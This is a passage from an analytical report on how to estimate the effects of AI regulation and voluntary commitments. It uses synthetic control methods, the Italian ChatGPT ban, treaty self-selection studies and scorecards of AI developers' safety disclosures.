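*Augmented synthetic control*, which Ben-Michael, Feller and Rothstein proposed in 2021, starts with the ordinary weights and then corrects for the mismatch that remains. In the example, suppose every rival closed a fifth of its distance to 100, so that the five later scores are 52, 60, 64, 68 and 80. Each extra point in a rival's starting score then goes with 0.8 extra points in its later score. The synthetic control started 15 points below the leader, so the evaluator adds 15 × 0.8 = 12 points to its later score of 80. The leader's counterfactual becomes 92, and the estimated effect is zero.

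This answer is correct if the pattern between 40 and 75 continues up to 90. If progress becomes much harder above 80, the correction is too large and audits will look less effective than they are. With noisy data, the usual version of the method shrinks the correction, which reduces the error if the pattern doesn't hold but also leaves some of the original mismatch uncorrected.

Ordinary regression also extrapolates, but less visibly. When Abadie and colleagues calculated the weights implicit in a regression for West Germany, several were negative, including −0.09 for Greece and −0.08 for Portugal. An augmented estimate at least starts from a synthetic control, so the evaluator can see how far the adjustment moves the estimate from it.

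*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2020) weights the controls so that their average runs parallel to the treated unit before the intervention, however far apart the two lines are. It also gives more weight to the years before the intervention that best predict the controls' later outcomes, then applies difference-in-differences to the weighted data. In the example, if the top rival gets all the weight, the leader's lead shrinks from 15 points to 12, so the estimated effect is −3. The method assumes that this lead would otherwise have stayed constant, which is doubtful for a test with a maximum score of 100.

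The choice of method makes a large difference even for California, where the ordinary fit was excellent. Arkhangelsky and colleagues estimate the average yearly effect of Proposition 99 three ways:

| Method | Packs per person | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

"Synthetic Difference in Differences" argues that when its method and synthetic control give different estimates, its own is often more credible. If so, the estimated effect of California's tobacco control programme, the best-known success of synthetic control, shrinks by a third, with an approximate 95% interval from −28 to +1.5 packs per person per year. Those two methods and ordinary difference in differences all estimate that the programme reduced smoking, but the largest estimate is about twice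 the smallest. An evaluator who has five rivals for comparison, instead of 38 states, should expect a wider spread.

### Comparing an actor with its own past

If no rival is a good comparison, the evaluator can use the treated actor's own record. In an *interrupted time series*, the evaluator fits a trend to the outcome before the intervention, extends it, and attributes any later departure from it to the intervention. Some early studies of Proposition 99 did this with California's cigarette sales. The method needs only one unit, but its estimate includes the effects of anything else that changed around the same time.

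The estimated effect also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Suppose a developer had 8 incidents in 2026, 16 in 2027, and 24 in 2028, its first year with auditors. A straight line through the first two counts predicts 24 for 2028, so the audits seem to have had no effect. But the first two counts fit yearly doubling just as well. If incidents were doubling along with the number of users, there would have been 32 in 2028 without the audits, which would mean the audits prevented a quarter of them.

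After making a prediction from a trend or a synthetic control, the evaluator has to decide whether the prediction error is unusually large. An *end-of-sample test* ranks it among the errors from earlier periods. If the first audited month has the largest error of all T months, the p-value is 1/T. The test compares only the treated developer's own errors, so it doesn't matter if its incidents fluctuate more than its rivals' do.

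Illinois's audits will begin exactly two years after California's incident reports did. An evaluator would then have 24 months of earlier data, so the smallest possible p-value for the first month of audits would be 1/25, or 0.04. With quarterly figures it would be 1/9. Audits will probably take a year or more to change anything, and with yearly totals the evaluator would have only two earlier years, so the smallest possible p-value would be 1/3.

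#### When the earlier fit is too good

Ranking the misses is fair only if the earlier ones come from periods that weren't used to fit the weights. A synthetic control's weights are fitted to make the earlier misses small, and with many controls and a short record those misses can be close to zero. Any ordinary miss after the intervention then looks very large by comparison.

Software can hide this problem. Xu's package gsynth estimates a relative of the synthetic control. In *A Response to Green and Aronow (2026)*, Xu (2026) acknowledges that until December 2025, one of the package's options failed to test its predictions on data left out of the fit. When a unit's errors persisted from one period to the next, the reported uncertainty was far too small.

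Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu designed their *conformal* method to deal with overfitting. The evaluator assumes an effect, such as audits preventing two incidents a month, and removes it from the audited months by adding two to each. She then fits the synthetic control to all the months, before and after the audits began, and ranks the misses. Because the weights are fitted to the audited months too, overfitting shrinks the misses in those months as well as in the earlier ones. She repeats this for other assumed effects, and the effects that the test doesn't reject form a confidence interval.

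Alvarez and colleagues describe two justifications for the method. If every ordering of the months was equally likely, the error rate is correct however short the record. If one month influences the next, the error rate is approximately correct provided the record is long and the misses are stationary.

#### What has to stay the same

A series is *stationary* if its average and spread don't change over time and the relationship between its values in two months depends only on how far apart the months are. Only the prediction errors have to be stationary, so incidents at a developer can double every year as long as the prediction doubles too. The tests also require *weak dependence*, which means that errors in months far apart are almost unrelated.

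Growth alone can break the first condition. Suppose the misses had a standard deviation of 1 incident before the audits, and this rises to 2 because the developer has more users. An evaluator who counts any miss larger than 1.96 incidents as significant would then get a false alarm 33% of the time instead of 5%. New models can also cause kinds of incidents that aren't in the earlier record.

A short record contains even less information when its months are correlated. If prediction errors one month apart have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further month, 24 months provide about as much information about the average error as 24 × (1 − 0.5)/(1 + 0.5) = 8 independent months. The analyst could go further back, but for AI that would include years when the products, the users and the meaning of "incident" were all different. A longer record is therefore far less helpful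 here than it is for West German GDP or Californian cigarette sales.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Evaluators can already study one sudden interruption caused by government action. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The company restored access on 28 April, after adding privacy information and age checks.

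Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to measure how the tool affected programmers' output. They collected hourly work records for more than 8,000 professional users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Difference-in-differences showed that output in Italy fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. They also built synthetic controls from daily data on Google searches and on the use of Tor, software that hides a user's location. Both sets of data showed Italians turning to tools for getting around the ban.

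The effect on output therefore lasted only two days of the four-week ban. Because output recovered so early, the end of the ban was not a useful second test. If output had stayed low until ChatGPT returned on 28 April and then jumped, the jump would have confirmed the effect of the ban. But programmers who had already found a way around the ban had little to gain when it ended.

The study has thousands of users but only one treated country, so anything else that affected Italian programmers in those two days would look like an effect of the ban. Even if the other 26 members of the European Union had all served as controls, Italy's smallest possible placebo p-value would have been 1/27, or 0.037. The hourly data help date the drop precisely, which rules out gradual causes such as a weakening economy, but a coincidental event in the same week could still explain it.

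A later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), gives reason for more caution. Using daily data on more than 36,000 users, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the ban briefly increased the quantity and quality of less experienced users' output, while experienced users became less productive at routine tasks. Those results are hard to reconcile with a general 50% drop in output. The sample and the measures changed between the versions, but Italy was the only treated country in both.

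The evidence that Italians got around the ban is more useful to a regulator, since it suggests that a national block on an online product may lose its effect within days. The study doesn't measure whether the ban made ChatGPT safer or better at protecting privacy. To find that out, an evaluator would have to look at what OpenAI changed to return to Italy.

### Share prices

Share prices of listed companies provide the long record that incident logs lack. An *event study* estimates how a share usually moves with the market, predicts its return on the day of some news, and treats the difference between the actual and predicted returns as the effect of the news. If a share normally moves 1.2% for every 1% the market moves, and it falls by 3.2% on a day when the market falls by 1%, its *abnormal return* is −2%. An evaluator can rank that return against the abnormal returns on the previous 250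 trading days, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/251. Daily returns are also much closer to stationary than incident counts, although their spread rises in turbulent periods.

Power is still low for a single company. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 1.5% a day, a one-day effect has to exceed about 2.9% to be significant, and the true effect must be about 4.2% for 80% power. For a company worth $2 trillion, that is $84 billion, far more than any plausible audit would cost. If the news comes out over five days, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √5 and the required effect rises to 9.4%.

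Investors anticipate most laws. If they already thought a bill had an 80% chance of passing, its passage would move a company's share price by only a fifth of the law's full effect, so a law that would cut the company's value by 5% would lower the price by just 1% that day. Averaging over several companies helps less than it might seem to, because the same law and the same news affect all of them on the same day.

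Even a clear result would show a change in expected profits, not in safety. An audit rule that prevented disasters at great expense could lower the share price, and one that only kept smaller rivals out of the market could raise it. An event study is therefore better suited to testing whether a rule will ruin the industry than whether it will protect the public.

A privately held developer has no daily share price, only valuations from funding rounds that may be months apart. The evaluator could study a listed company that owns part of the developer, but the effect on that company's shares would be smaller. If the stake makes up 5% of the investor's market value, a rule that cut the developer's value by a fifth would lower the investor's share price by 1%, about a third of the drop the evaluator would need for a statistically significant result.

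## Self-selection and spillovers, with evidence from treaties

Longer incident records, more control units and more trading days make an estimate less noisy, but they don't remove bias from self-selection or spillovers. Self-selection occurs when actors join an agreement because they already meant to do what it requires. A spillover occurs when the agreement changes the conduct of rivals that never joined. An evaluator who ignored either problem would get the same wrong answer with six thousand developers as with six, only with a narrower confidence interval.

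Political scientists have argued about self-selection into treaties for decades. They have had well over a hundred countries to study, and they still disagree.

### Promises that are easy to keep

In the early 1990s several scholars, including the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, observed that states mostly comply with their treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They argued that when a state breaks a treaty, the usual causes are vague wording, weak administration or unexpected economic change. They therefore recommended technical help, openness and discussion, with hardly any role for sanctions.

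Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the observation but not the remedy. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds few in either place. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals have probably switched to easier music. Similarly, states choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

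Compliance rates don't measure what Downs and colleagues call the *depth of cooperation*, the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose two developers would each have run 9 safety tests on every model without making any promise. One promises to run 10 and does, so it complies fully but adds only one test per model. The other promises 30 and runs 20, so it breaks its promise but adds 11. Ranked by compliance rate, the first promise still comes out ahead.

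Deeper treaties also need more enforcement. Downs and colleagues give the example of two states that each start with a tariff of 100%. Each state gains by cheating on an agreed cut, and the other can respond by abandoning the agreement for a while. The threat of two periods without the agreement can sustain a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even the threat of permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the invented payoffs, but the pattern explains why shallow treaties can have excellent compliance with almost no enforcement. Their compliance is therefore poor evidence that a demanding treaty would survive with so little enforcement.

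This doesn't show that treaties fail. Even a 5% tariff cut is an effect, and a treaty may help a state that already intended to comply resist later pressure to stop. Downs and colleagues show only that compliance can't settle the question, because a treaty's depth depends on what states would have done without it, which nobody observes. They suggest estimating that behavior from the situation when the states signed or from the earlier trend, and admit that both estimates are crude.

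### A promise about foreign payments

The longest statistical argument about self-selection concerns Article VIII of the founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Members that accept the article commit to letting people buy foreign currency for ordinary international payments such as imports, interest and money sent to relatives. Governments short of foreign currency are often tempted to restrict these payments. Acceptance is voluntary, but a country can't withdraw it.

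Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, used data on 133 countries from 1967 to 1997 to test whether those that had accepted Article VIII were less likely to restrict payments in a given year. Her regression controlled for growth, reserves, swings in trade prices, use of IMF loans and the time since the country last had restrictions. For otherwise average countries, the estimated probability of restrictions was 87% without the commitment and 69% with it. The difference reached about 27 percentage points two years after a country had lifted its restrictions and had almost vanished after six.

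Simmons argued that governments comply because breaking a public legal promise would damage their reputation with investors. She acknowledged in a footnote that countries don't accept Article VIII at random and that her estimate did not model this. Her defence was that the promise is permanent, so over several decades a government is bound to face moments when restrictions would be convenient, including some it could not have foreseen when it signed.

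von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data. Signatories had restrictions in 350 of 1,354 yearly observations (26%), and non-signatories in 1,326 of 1,746 (76%). Simmons's controls therefore accounted for more than half of a raw gap of 50 points. But von Stein suspected that part of the rest came from something no data set records, such as a government's commitment to liberal economic policy. The IMF's own practice added to the suspicion. Its staff usually pressed a country to remove its restrictions first and to sign afterwards.

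Her method belongs to a family named after the economist James Heckman. It gives each country two hidden scores:

- propensity to sign = measured conditions + μ
- propensity to restrict = measured conditions + ε

The terms μ and ε stand for everything the data leave out. If a country signs although its economic conditions make that unlikely, it probably has a high μ. If such countries also restrict payments less than their conditions predict, they tend to have a low ε, and some unmeasured trait probably lies behind both. The model estimates this correlation, ρ, and removes its contribution from the treaty's apparent effect. (Von Stein used separate restriction equations for signatories and non-signatories, so she had two correlations to estimate.)

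For signatories, ρ was −0.53 and highly significant. For non-signatories, it was −0.34, with a p-value of 0.13. After allowing for these correlations, she estimated that signing reduced the probability of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country had lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. She calculated that self-selection accounted for 31% to 95% of the effect in the standard model, depending on the year. She concluded that Article VIII works mainly as a screen. Joining is hard enough to keep out countries that wouldn't comply, so investors can learn something from a country's membership even if signing doesn't change how any country behaves.

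### The reply

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in the same issue of the journal with *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, pointing out that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a promise has serious consequences, only governments that expect to keep it will make it, so anyone who believes treaties constrain governments should also expect them to screen. Evidence that signatories already differed from other governments therefore doesn't show that signing had no effect on them.

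They also found a technical fault in von Stein's model. To stop the years after signing from influencing the signing equation, she had added a variable that equals 1 in those years. Only signatories can have a 1, so a 1 predicts signing perfectly. The best-fitting coefficient is then infinite, and any finite estimate the software reports is wrong. The model gave 1,232 observations a probability of signing above 0.999999.

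Setting that fault aside, Simmons and Hopkins changed one assumption at a time. When they fixed both correlations at zero, which assumes no hidden self-selection, von Stein's model gave an effect of 13.7 points in the first year after the last restriction. When they let the correlations vary, it gave 9.8 points, so hidden self-selection accounted for about 4 points. Most of the drop from Simmons's original figure came from other choices, mainly how each model adjusted for the time since the last restriction.

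Simmons and Hopkins made their own estimate by *matching*, which pairs each treated unit with an untreated one that looks the same on the measured variables. They cut the records into six-year windows and took 66 in which a country signed in the fifth year, with another 1,634 available as controls. Most of the controls were useless, because their average predicted chance of signing was 2%, compared with 43% for the signatories. Depending on how missing data were filled in, between 42 and 47 signatories had an adequate match. Simmons and Hopkins also matched on signs of a liberal government, such as open capital markets and membership of the world trade agreement.

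| Estimate | Reduction in the probability of restrictions |
|---|---|
| Raw gap between signatories and non-signatories | 50 points |
| Simmons, with economic controls | 18 points, and up to 27 soon after restrictions end |
| von Stein, with hidden self-selection modelled | 13 points in the first year without restrictions, then almost none |
| Simmons and Hopkins, with matched countries | 24 points in the year after signing |

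The last three rows measure the effect at slightly different moments, so they aren't perfectly comparable. The matched estimate has a 95% confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points, which includes both von Stein's 13 and Simmons's 27. It is evidence that the effect is above zero, but it is too imprecise to show which of them is closer. Matching also removes only the differences that researchers have measured. If two governments look alike in the data and only one signs, it presumably had a reason that the data don't include.

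On balance, the reply weakens von Stein's estimate more than her suspicion. The fault in her model makes the 31% to 95% range unreliable. But countries that would eventually sign had fewer restrictions than countries that never signed, even many years before signing, and that pattern doesn't depend on her model. The treaty probably had some effect, and a simple comparison of signatories with everyone else greatly exaggerates it. Even this limited conclusion required 3,100 yearly observations and a form of conduct that the IMF records every year.

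### Nuclear weapons, and treaties in general

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars nearly all its members from acquiring nuclear weapons, and a country that never wanted them loses nothing by joining. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes three kinds of member. Some never wanted a bomb. Others did, but joined reluctantly under pressure from allies or to get help with civilian nuclear technology. A few joined under one government, and a later government regretted it. The treaty constrains only the last two kinds, which have strong reason to pretend to be the first. Of the 13 statistical studies that CSIS lists, 6 found an association between the treaty and less proliferation, and 7 had mixed results or no significant result.

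In 2016, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu made the most careful attempt to correct for self-selection into the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. They estimated each country's probability of ratifying the treaty in a given year from its measured characteristics, then matched members with non-members whose probability was similar. In the matched sample, the estimated annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65% for non-members and 1.14% for members. Their sensitivity tests suggested that an unmeasured difference between the two groups would have to be quite large to reverse the finding.

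An invented example shows what "quite large" could mean. Suppose the treaty has no effect, and that countries secretly determined to have a bomb pursue one in 20% of years, while the rest do so in 0.5%. Self-selection alone would produce Fuhrmann and Lupu's two figures if about 32% of the matched non-members were secretly determined, compared with about 3% of the members. A tenfold difference between countries with similar observed characteristics is a strong assumption, but not an absurd one, because wanting a bomb is the most obvious reason to stay out of the treaty.

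CSIS calls the study the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can settle the question. It borrows the term *fundamentally unidentified question* from the economists Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke, who use it for cases in which no available data can separate the cause from other influences. Because weapons programmes are secret, historians also disagree about when some of them began and ended, and there are so few cases that recoding one or two can change a result. CSIS falls back on close study of individual countries, where some of the uncertainty about dates remains.

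A much wider review, by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in PNAS in 2022, gathered 224 studies of treaties in many fields. It concluded that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed likely to improve treaties in the other fields, which fits the argument of Downs and colleagues. Pooling studies reduces noise but doesn't remove any bias they share. Article VIII is a finance treaty, so the dispute over it concerns the kind of agreement that did best in the review. The bias can also make a treaty look worse than it is, for example if governments join a human rights treaty because they are under pressure over a bad record.

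### Changing before the rule begins

In von Stein's data, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31% over roughly the four years before they signed. An evaluator who used the year before signing as the baseline would find that Article VIII changed little, but with a baseline five years earlier she would find a very large improvement. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on why the countries removed their restrictions.

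The fall is self-selection if the countries liberalised for their own reasons and signed because they had nothing left to give up. If they liberalised because they intended to sign, it is *anticipation*, an effect of the treaty that occurs before they sign. Von Stein favours self-selection. She notes that countries restricted payments less in the year they signed than in the years that followed, which would be odd if they were trying to build a reputation. Simmons and Hopkins reply that a government worried about breaking its word would naturally practise complying before it signed, and that counting this early compliance would make the treaty's effect larger than Simmons had estimated.

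The low point in the signing year also has a simpler explanation. Von Stein mentions that the IMF generally didn't let countries sign while they still had restrictions. If some governments removed restrictions to qualify, the entry requirement changed their conduct even if the legal promise didn't. Any voluntary AI scheme with a real entry requirement could have the same effect, and a comparison that starts on the day of signing would miss it.

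Compulsory rules have the same problem with dates. The Illinois law, for example, gives developers about a year and a half to prepare before audits begin in 2028. Suppose a developer had 10 incidents in the year before the law passed, 7 in 2027 while it prepared for the audits, and 6 in 2028. Comparing 2028 with 2027 gives a reduction of one incident. Comparing 2028 with the year before the law passed gives a reduction of four, but that also reflects the effects of everything else that changed over the period.

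Anticipation can also make a rule look better than it is. Suppose a developer usually releases four models every six months. To avoid the auditors, it releases six in the second half of 2027 and only two in the first half of 2028. The audits appear to have cut releases by two thirds, although the total over the twelve months is still eight. If the rushed models are also the least tested, they will add incidents in 2027 and make 2028 look safer by comparison.

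An evaluator can guard against this by using a baseline from before anyone expected the rule and leaving out the months between that baseline and the rule. It is hard to tell when companies began to expect a law, because a bill may spend a year in committee and their lobbyists often know its chances better than the public does.

### When rivals react

Suppose two developers, A and B, both plan to release a model on 1 June. A regulator randomly picks A for an audit, and A delays its release by three months to fix what the auditors find. B takes advantage of the delay and releases one month early.

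| | Planned release | Actual release | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (audited) | 1 June | 1 September | +3 months |
| B (not audited) | 1 June | 1 May | −1 month |

The evaluator compares the two developers and finds that the audited one released its model four months later than the other. But the average delay across both is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 month. A legislator who wanted more time to prepare for powerful models might care about neither number, because the first of the two models comes out a month earlier than it would have without the audit.

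Rivals can also improve together. Suppose auditors help A raise its score on a safety test by 10 points, and A publishes a summary of its changes. B copies the cheaper fixes and gains 6 points. Comparing A with B shows a benefit of only 4 points, although the average gain is 8. An evaluator could easily report that the audits were disappointing, even though they raised both companies' scores.

Let a be the effect of A's audit on A, and b its effect on B. The comparison gives a − b, while the average effect is (a + b) / 2. The comparison is too large if B moves in the opposite direction from A, and too small if B moves in the same direction. Repeating the experiment with a hundred similar pairs would estimate a − b more precisely, but would not determine a or b separately. To estimate each one, the evaluator needs to know what both developers would have done if nobody had been audited.

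A mandate would have yet another effect, because no unaudited rival would be left to react. If A and B were both audited, B couldn't exploit A's delay in the same way, and both might be three months late. Or each might work faster for fear that the other would finish its audit first. We couldn't infer either outcome from an experiment in which only one of them was audited.

Simmons's study contains signs of spillovers between states. With each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of a region's countries that had accepted Article VIII, the remaining countries' rate of acceptance rose by about 31%. Signatories were also much more likely to break their promise when their neighbours had restrictions. If one country's signature leads its neighbours to liberalise, comparing signatories with those neighbours will understate what the treaty achieved. Simmons controlled for many economic conditions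 but couldn't completely rule out that regional pressures, rather than imitation, explained the clustering.

### Separate markets

Statisticians can measure spillovers if they assume where the spillovers stop. Under *partial interference*, units belong to separate groups, and an intervention on one unit can affect others in its group but none outside it.

Hygiene inspections of restaurants are a good example, because restaurants compete mainly with others in the same town. Suppose a researcher picks 20 of 40 towns at random and sends inspectors to a random half of the restaurants in each. Average hygiene scores rise by 10 points at the inspected restaurants and by 6 at their uninspected neighbours, and don't change in the other 20 towns. Those towns are the baseline that was missing for A and B. The researcher can report an effect of 10 points on inspected restaurants, a spillover of 6, and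 an average gain of 8 in towns where half the restaurants were inspected. To learn what a mandate would do, she could also have every restaurant inspected in a third set of towns.

The independent units in this design are the towns, however many restaurants each one has. Frontier developers are so closely connected that they may all count as one town. At best, the American and Chinese industries might count as two, but methods and openly released models spread between them too. If audits are randomly assigned to one of two markets, there are only two possible assignments, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 0.5.

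Switching audits on and off for the whole market would leave no unaudited rival to react. But the evaluator would then be comparing the market with its own past, which brings problems of carry-over and changing trends.

#### Exposure mappings

If an evaluator can't divide the developers into separate groups, they can instead specify which features of the audit assignment matter for each one. This rule, called an *exposure mapping*, sorts the 64 ways of distributing audits among six developers into a few categories and treats everything within a category as equivalent.

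Suppose each of the six invented developers has one close rival, so that A competes with D, B with E, and C with F. The evaluator assumes that each developer's outcome depends only on whether it and its rival are audited. This reduces the 64 possibilities to four for each developer. If the regulator audits three of the six at random, each developer's chances of being in these four situations are as follows.

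| Exposure | Share of the 20 draws |
|---|---|
| Audited, rival not audited | 30% |
| Not audited, rival audited | 30% |
| Both audited | 20% |
| Neither audited | 20% |

The last row is the baseline, and it may be empty. In 8 of the 20 draws, each pair has exactly one audited developer, so no developer is free of exposure. In the other 12, exactly one pair has no audits, so the baseline is just two companies that compete with each other. With 600 developers in 300 pairs, every row would almost always contain plenty of developers.

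The mapping also has to be right. If C's audit affects D as well as F, some of the developers in the baseline row are in fact exposed. An evaluator with hundreds of units could try several mappings and check whether the answer changes. With six, she has to choose one based on what she knows about the industry, and other experts may reasonably choose another.

An easier safeguard is to record plans before the lottery. The regulator could ask every developer to file its intended release dates in confidence. B's filing would show that it had planned to release on 1 June, and the evaluator could see that it moved the release forward by a month. She would still have to assume that B hadn't filed a misleading date and would otherwise have kept to its plan, which software companies often fail to do. But she would at least have separate estimates for A and B.

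### Voluntary AI agreements

All these problems arise together when an evaluator compares companies that signed an agreement, such as the White House accord or the EU code, with companies that didn't. Suppose that a year after signing, the signatories score 20 points higher than the others on some measure of safety practice. Very different histories could have produced that gap.

| Lead that signatories would have had anyway | Points that non-signatories copied | True effect on signatories |
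|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 4 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 25 |

The true effect of signing is the observed gap between signatories and non-signatories, minus the lead signatories would have had anyway, plus whatever non-signatories copied. An evaluator can see only the gap. Measuring the companies' scores just before signing would help estimate the lead only if signatories had not already changed their conduct in order to sign, and would help estimate the copying only if non-signatories had not yet begun to copy.

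Self-selection is probably the largest of these biases for the agreements so far, because their terms stay close to what the leading companies were doing or had said they would do. By the standard of Downs and colleagues, the Seoul promise to publish a safety policy was shallow for companies that already had one, so their full compliance would reveal little about its effect. The promise may have been much deeper for a company with no policy and no plans for one. An evaluator would therefore learn more from the late and reluctant signatories than from the companies that already had policies, though only a few signatories were late and reluctant.

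Spillovers are probably strongest where an agreement produces something public. A rival that hasn't signed can easily copy a published safety policy, but not a confidential report by an outside auditor. Comparing signatories with non-signatories will therefore tend to understate the effect of promises to publish. The same comparison could overstate the effect of promises that slow a company down, since a non-signatory may use the delay to get ahead.

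Anticipation affects both groups. A company that expects the White House accord's steps to become law has a reason to prepare even if it refused to sign. If Amazon hired an outside auditor next year, the accord, the prospect of a law, or a customer might have prompted it. In all three cases, the comparison would count the hire as evidence against the accord.

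## Scorecards of AI developers' conduct

Since 2023, several groups of researchers have scored AI developers by comparing what they publish with a list of criteria. Suppose a company promised in July 2023 to pay outsiders who find faults in its models. If it was running such a scheme at the end of 2024, it had *complied*. If it had no scheme before the promise, its conduct had also *changed*. But the promise had an *effect* only if the company wouldn't have started the scheme anyway. Most scorecards measure compliance, or only the wording of a promise, and readers can easily mistake a high score for an effect.

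### Eight promises to the White House

The companies that signed the White House's voluntary commitments made eight promises. They promised to attack their own models to find weaknesses (*red-teaming*), share information about risks, and protect their *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. They also promised to reward outsiders who report faults, mark AI-generated audio and images, report publicly on their models, study risks to society, and apply AI to society's greatest challenges. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

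In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the text of these promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company got one point for each indicator for which the search found enough evidence.

OpenAI did best, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple did worst, with 4 (13%). The average is 52% in the first version of the study, and 53% or 54% in different parts of the conference version. Companies did worst on the promise to protect model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The conference version also gives 22.9% for this promise, which can't be right. The promise has three indicators and no company satisfied all three, so the five companies that scored above zero could have earned at most 10 of the 48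 available points, or 20.8%.

Outsiders can't inspect these companies, so Wang and colleagues scored what the companies disclosed. They left out leaks and press reports because they thought it fairer for each company to control its own score, and they argue that public promises call for public evidence. But only the promise about public reporting obliged companies to publish anything. A zero therefore means only that the researchers found no evidence of action. Zeros are hardest to interpret for model weights, because a company may keep its defences secret so that they work. The 11 zeros could come from companies that are careless, that are discreet, or that have few models to protect.

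Earning a point can be equally uninformative. Companies averaged 92% for marking AI-generated content, largely because those that make no audio or image models got the points automatically. All 16 companies got a point for belonging to the same government-run consortium. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

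The study offers partial evidence that the companies kept their promise, but it does not show whether their conduct changed, because it has no scores from before they signed. Its search script looked for what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, about half a year before the first signatures, so some points may be for conduct that predates the promise.

Wang and colleagues also had no data on companies that didn't sign, so they could compare only early signatories with later ones. The July 2023 group scored 69% on average and the September group 45%. They suggest that the promises were a better fit for the business of the first group, which included OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the gap shouldn't be read as the effect of two extra months under the commitments. They recommend that future signatories report on their actions after six months, partly to clarify whether the commitments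 changed what they did.

### Three editions of a transparency index

Repeating a scorecard can measure change if it keeps measuring the same thing. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) introduced an index that scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about the making, properties and use of their main AI model. The paper warned that future editions would adjust the indicators.

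| Edition | Developers | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public documents |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports from all 14 developers |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Reports from 7 developers, public documents for 6 |

The indicators stayed the same in 2024, but developers now submitted their own reports. Each report disclosed new information about 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the 21-point rise. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) concludes that the index, together with other interventions, drives improvements in transparency. There is good evidence for the narrower claim that the index increased disclosure, because the researchers requested the reports and the companies probably wouldn't have published most of the new facts that spring otherwise. But this doesn't show that any company built or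 tested its models differently.

The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged. Of the others, 55 are new and 36 are adapted from earlier ones, often with stricter requirements. For example, a vague list of what a model can do used to earn a point, but a developer now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

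The set of companies also changed in 2025, when Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index. xAI and Midjourney shared the lowest score, 14. Based on the study's figures for groups of companies, the average would be about 49 without the four newcomers. Their entry therefore accounts for about 8 points of the 17-point drop in the average, and the new rubric accounts for an unknown share of the rest.

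Amazon, Google and Meta all sent in reports in both years, so a change in whether they reported can't explain their lower scores. Amazon fell by 2 points, Google by 6 and Meta by 29. A stricter rubric alone doesn't easily explain Meta's drop, unless the new indicators suited Meta especially badly. Mistral fell by 37 points, but it sent in a report in 2024 and not in 2025, so it may have stopped cooperating with the index without becoming much more secretive elsewhere.

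The clearest evidence of change comes from individual facts rather than the index's average. For example, the Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

Wan and colleagues also found that signatories of the EU code scored slightly higher than other companies. But the researchers and companies compiled the reports in May and June 2025, before any company signed the code that August, so signing can't explain much of the difference unless the companies were already preparing for it. More likely, the signatories were already somewhat more open.

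### Policies on paper

Other scorecards examine the safety policies in which developers describe how they will handle dangerous models. METR checks each of the twelve policies published by December 2025 for nine elements. All twelve include some form of accountability, eleven cover the security of model weights, and seven commit to tests designed to bring out a model's full capabilities.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

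The two studies report different results mainly because they apply different standards. METR accepts a stated intention to set up oversight as accountability, and finds accountability in every policy. Stelling and colleagues look for specific arrangements, such as an executive responsible for risk. They give a median score of 20% for governance, and seven of the twelve policies score zero on internal audit. Neither study tests whether a company follows its policy, and Stelling and colleagues warn that it may not.

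The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts used public documents, news articles and the companies' answers to a survey.

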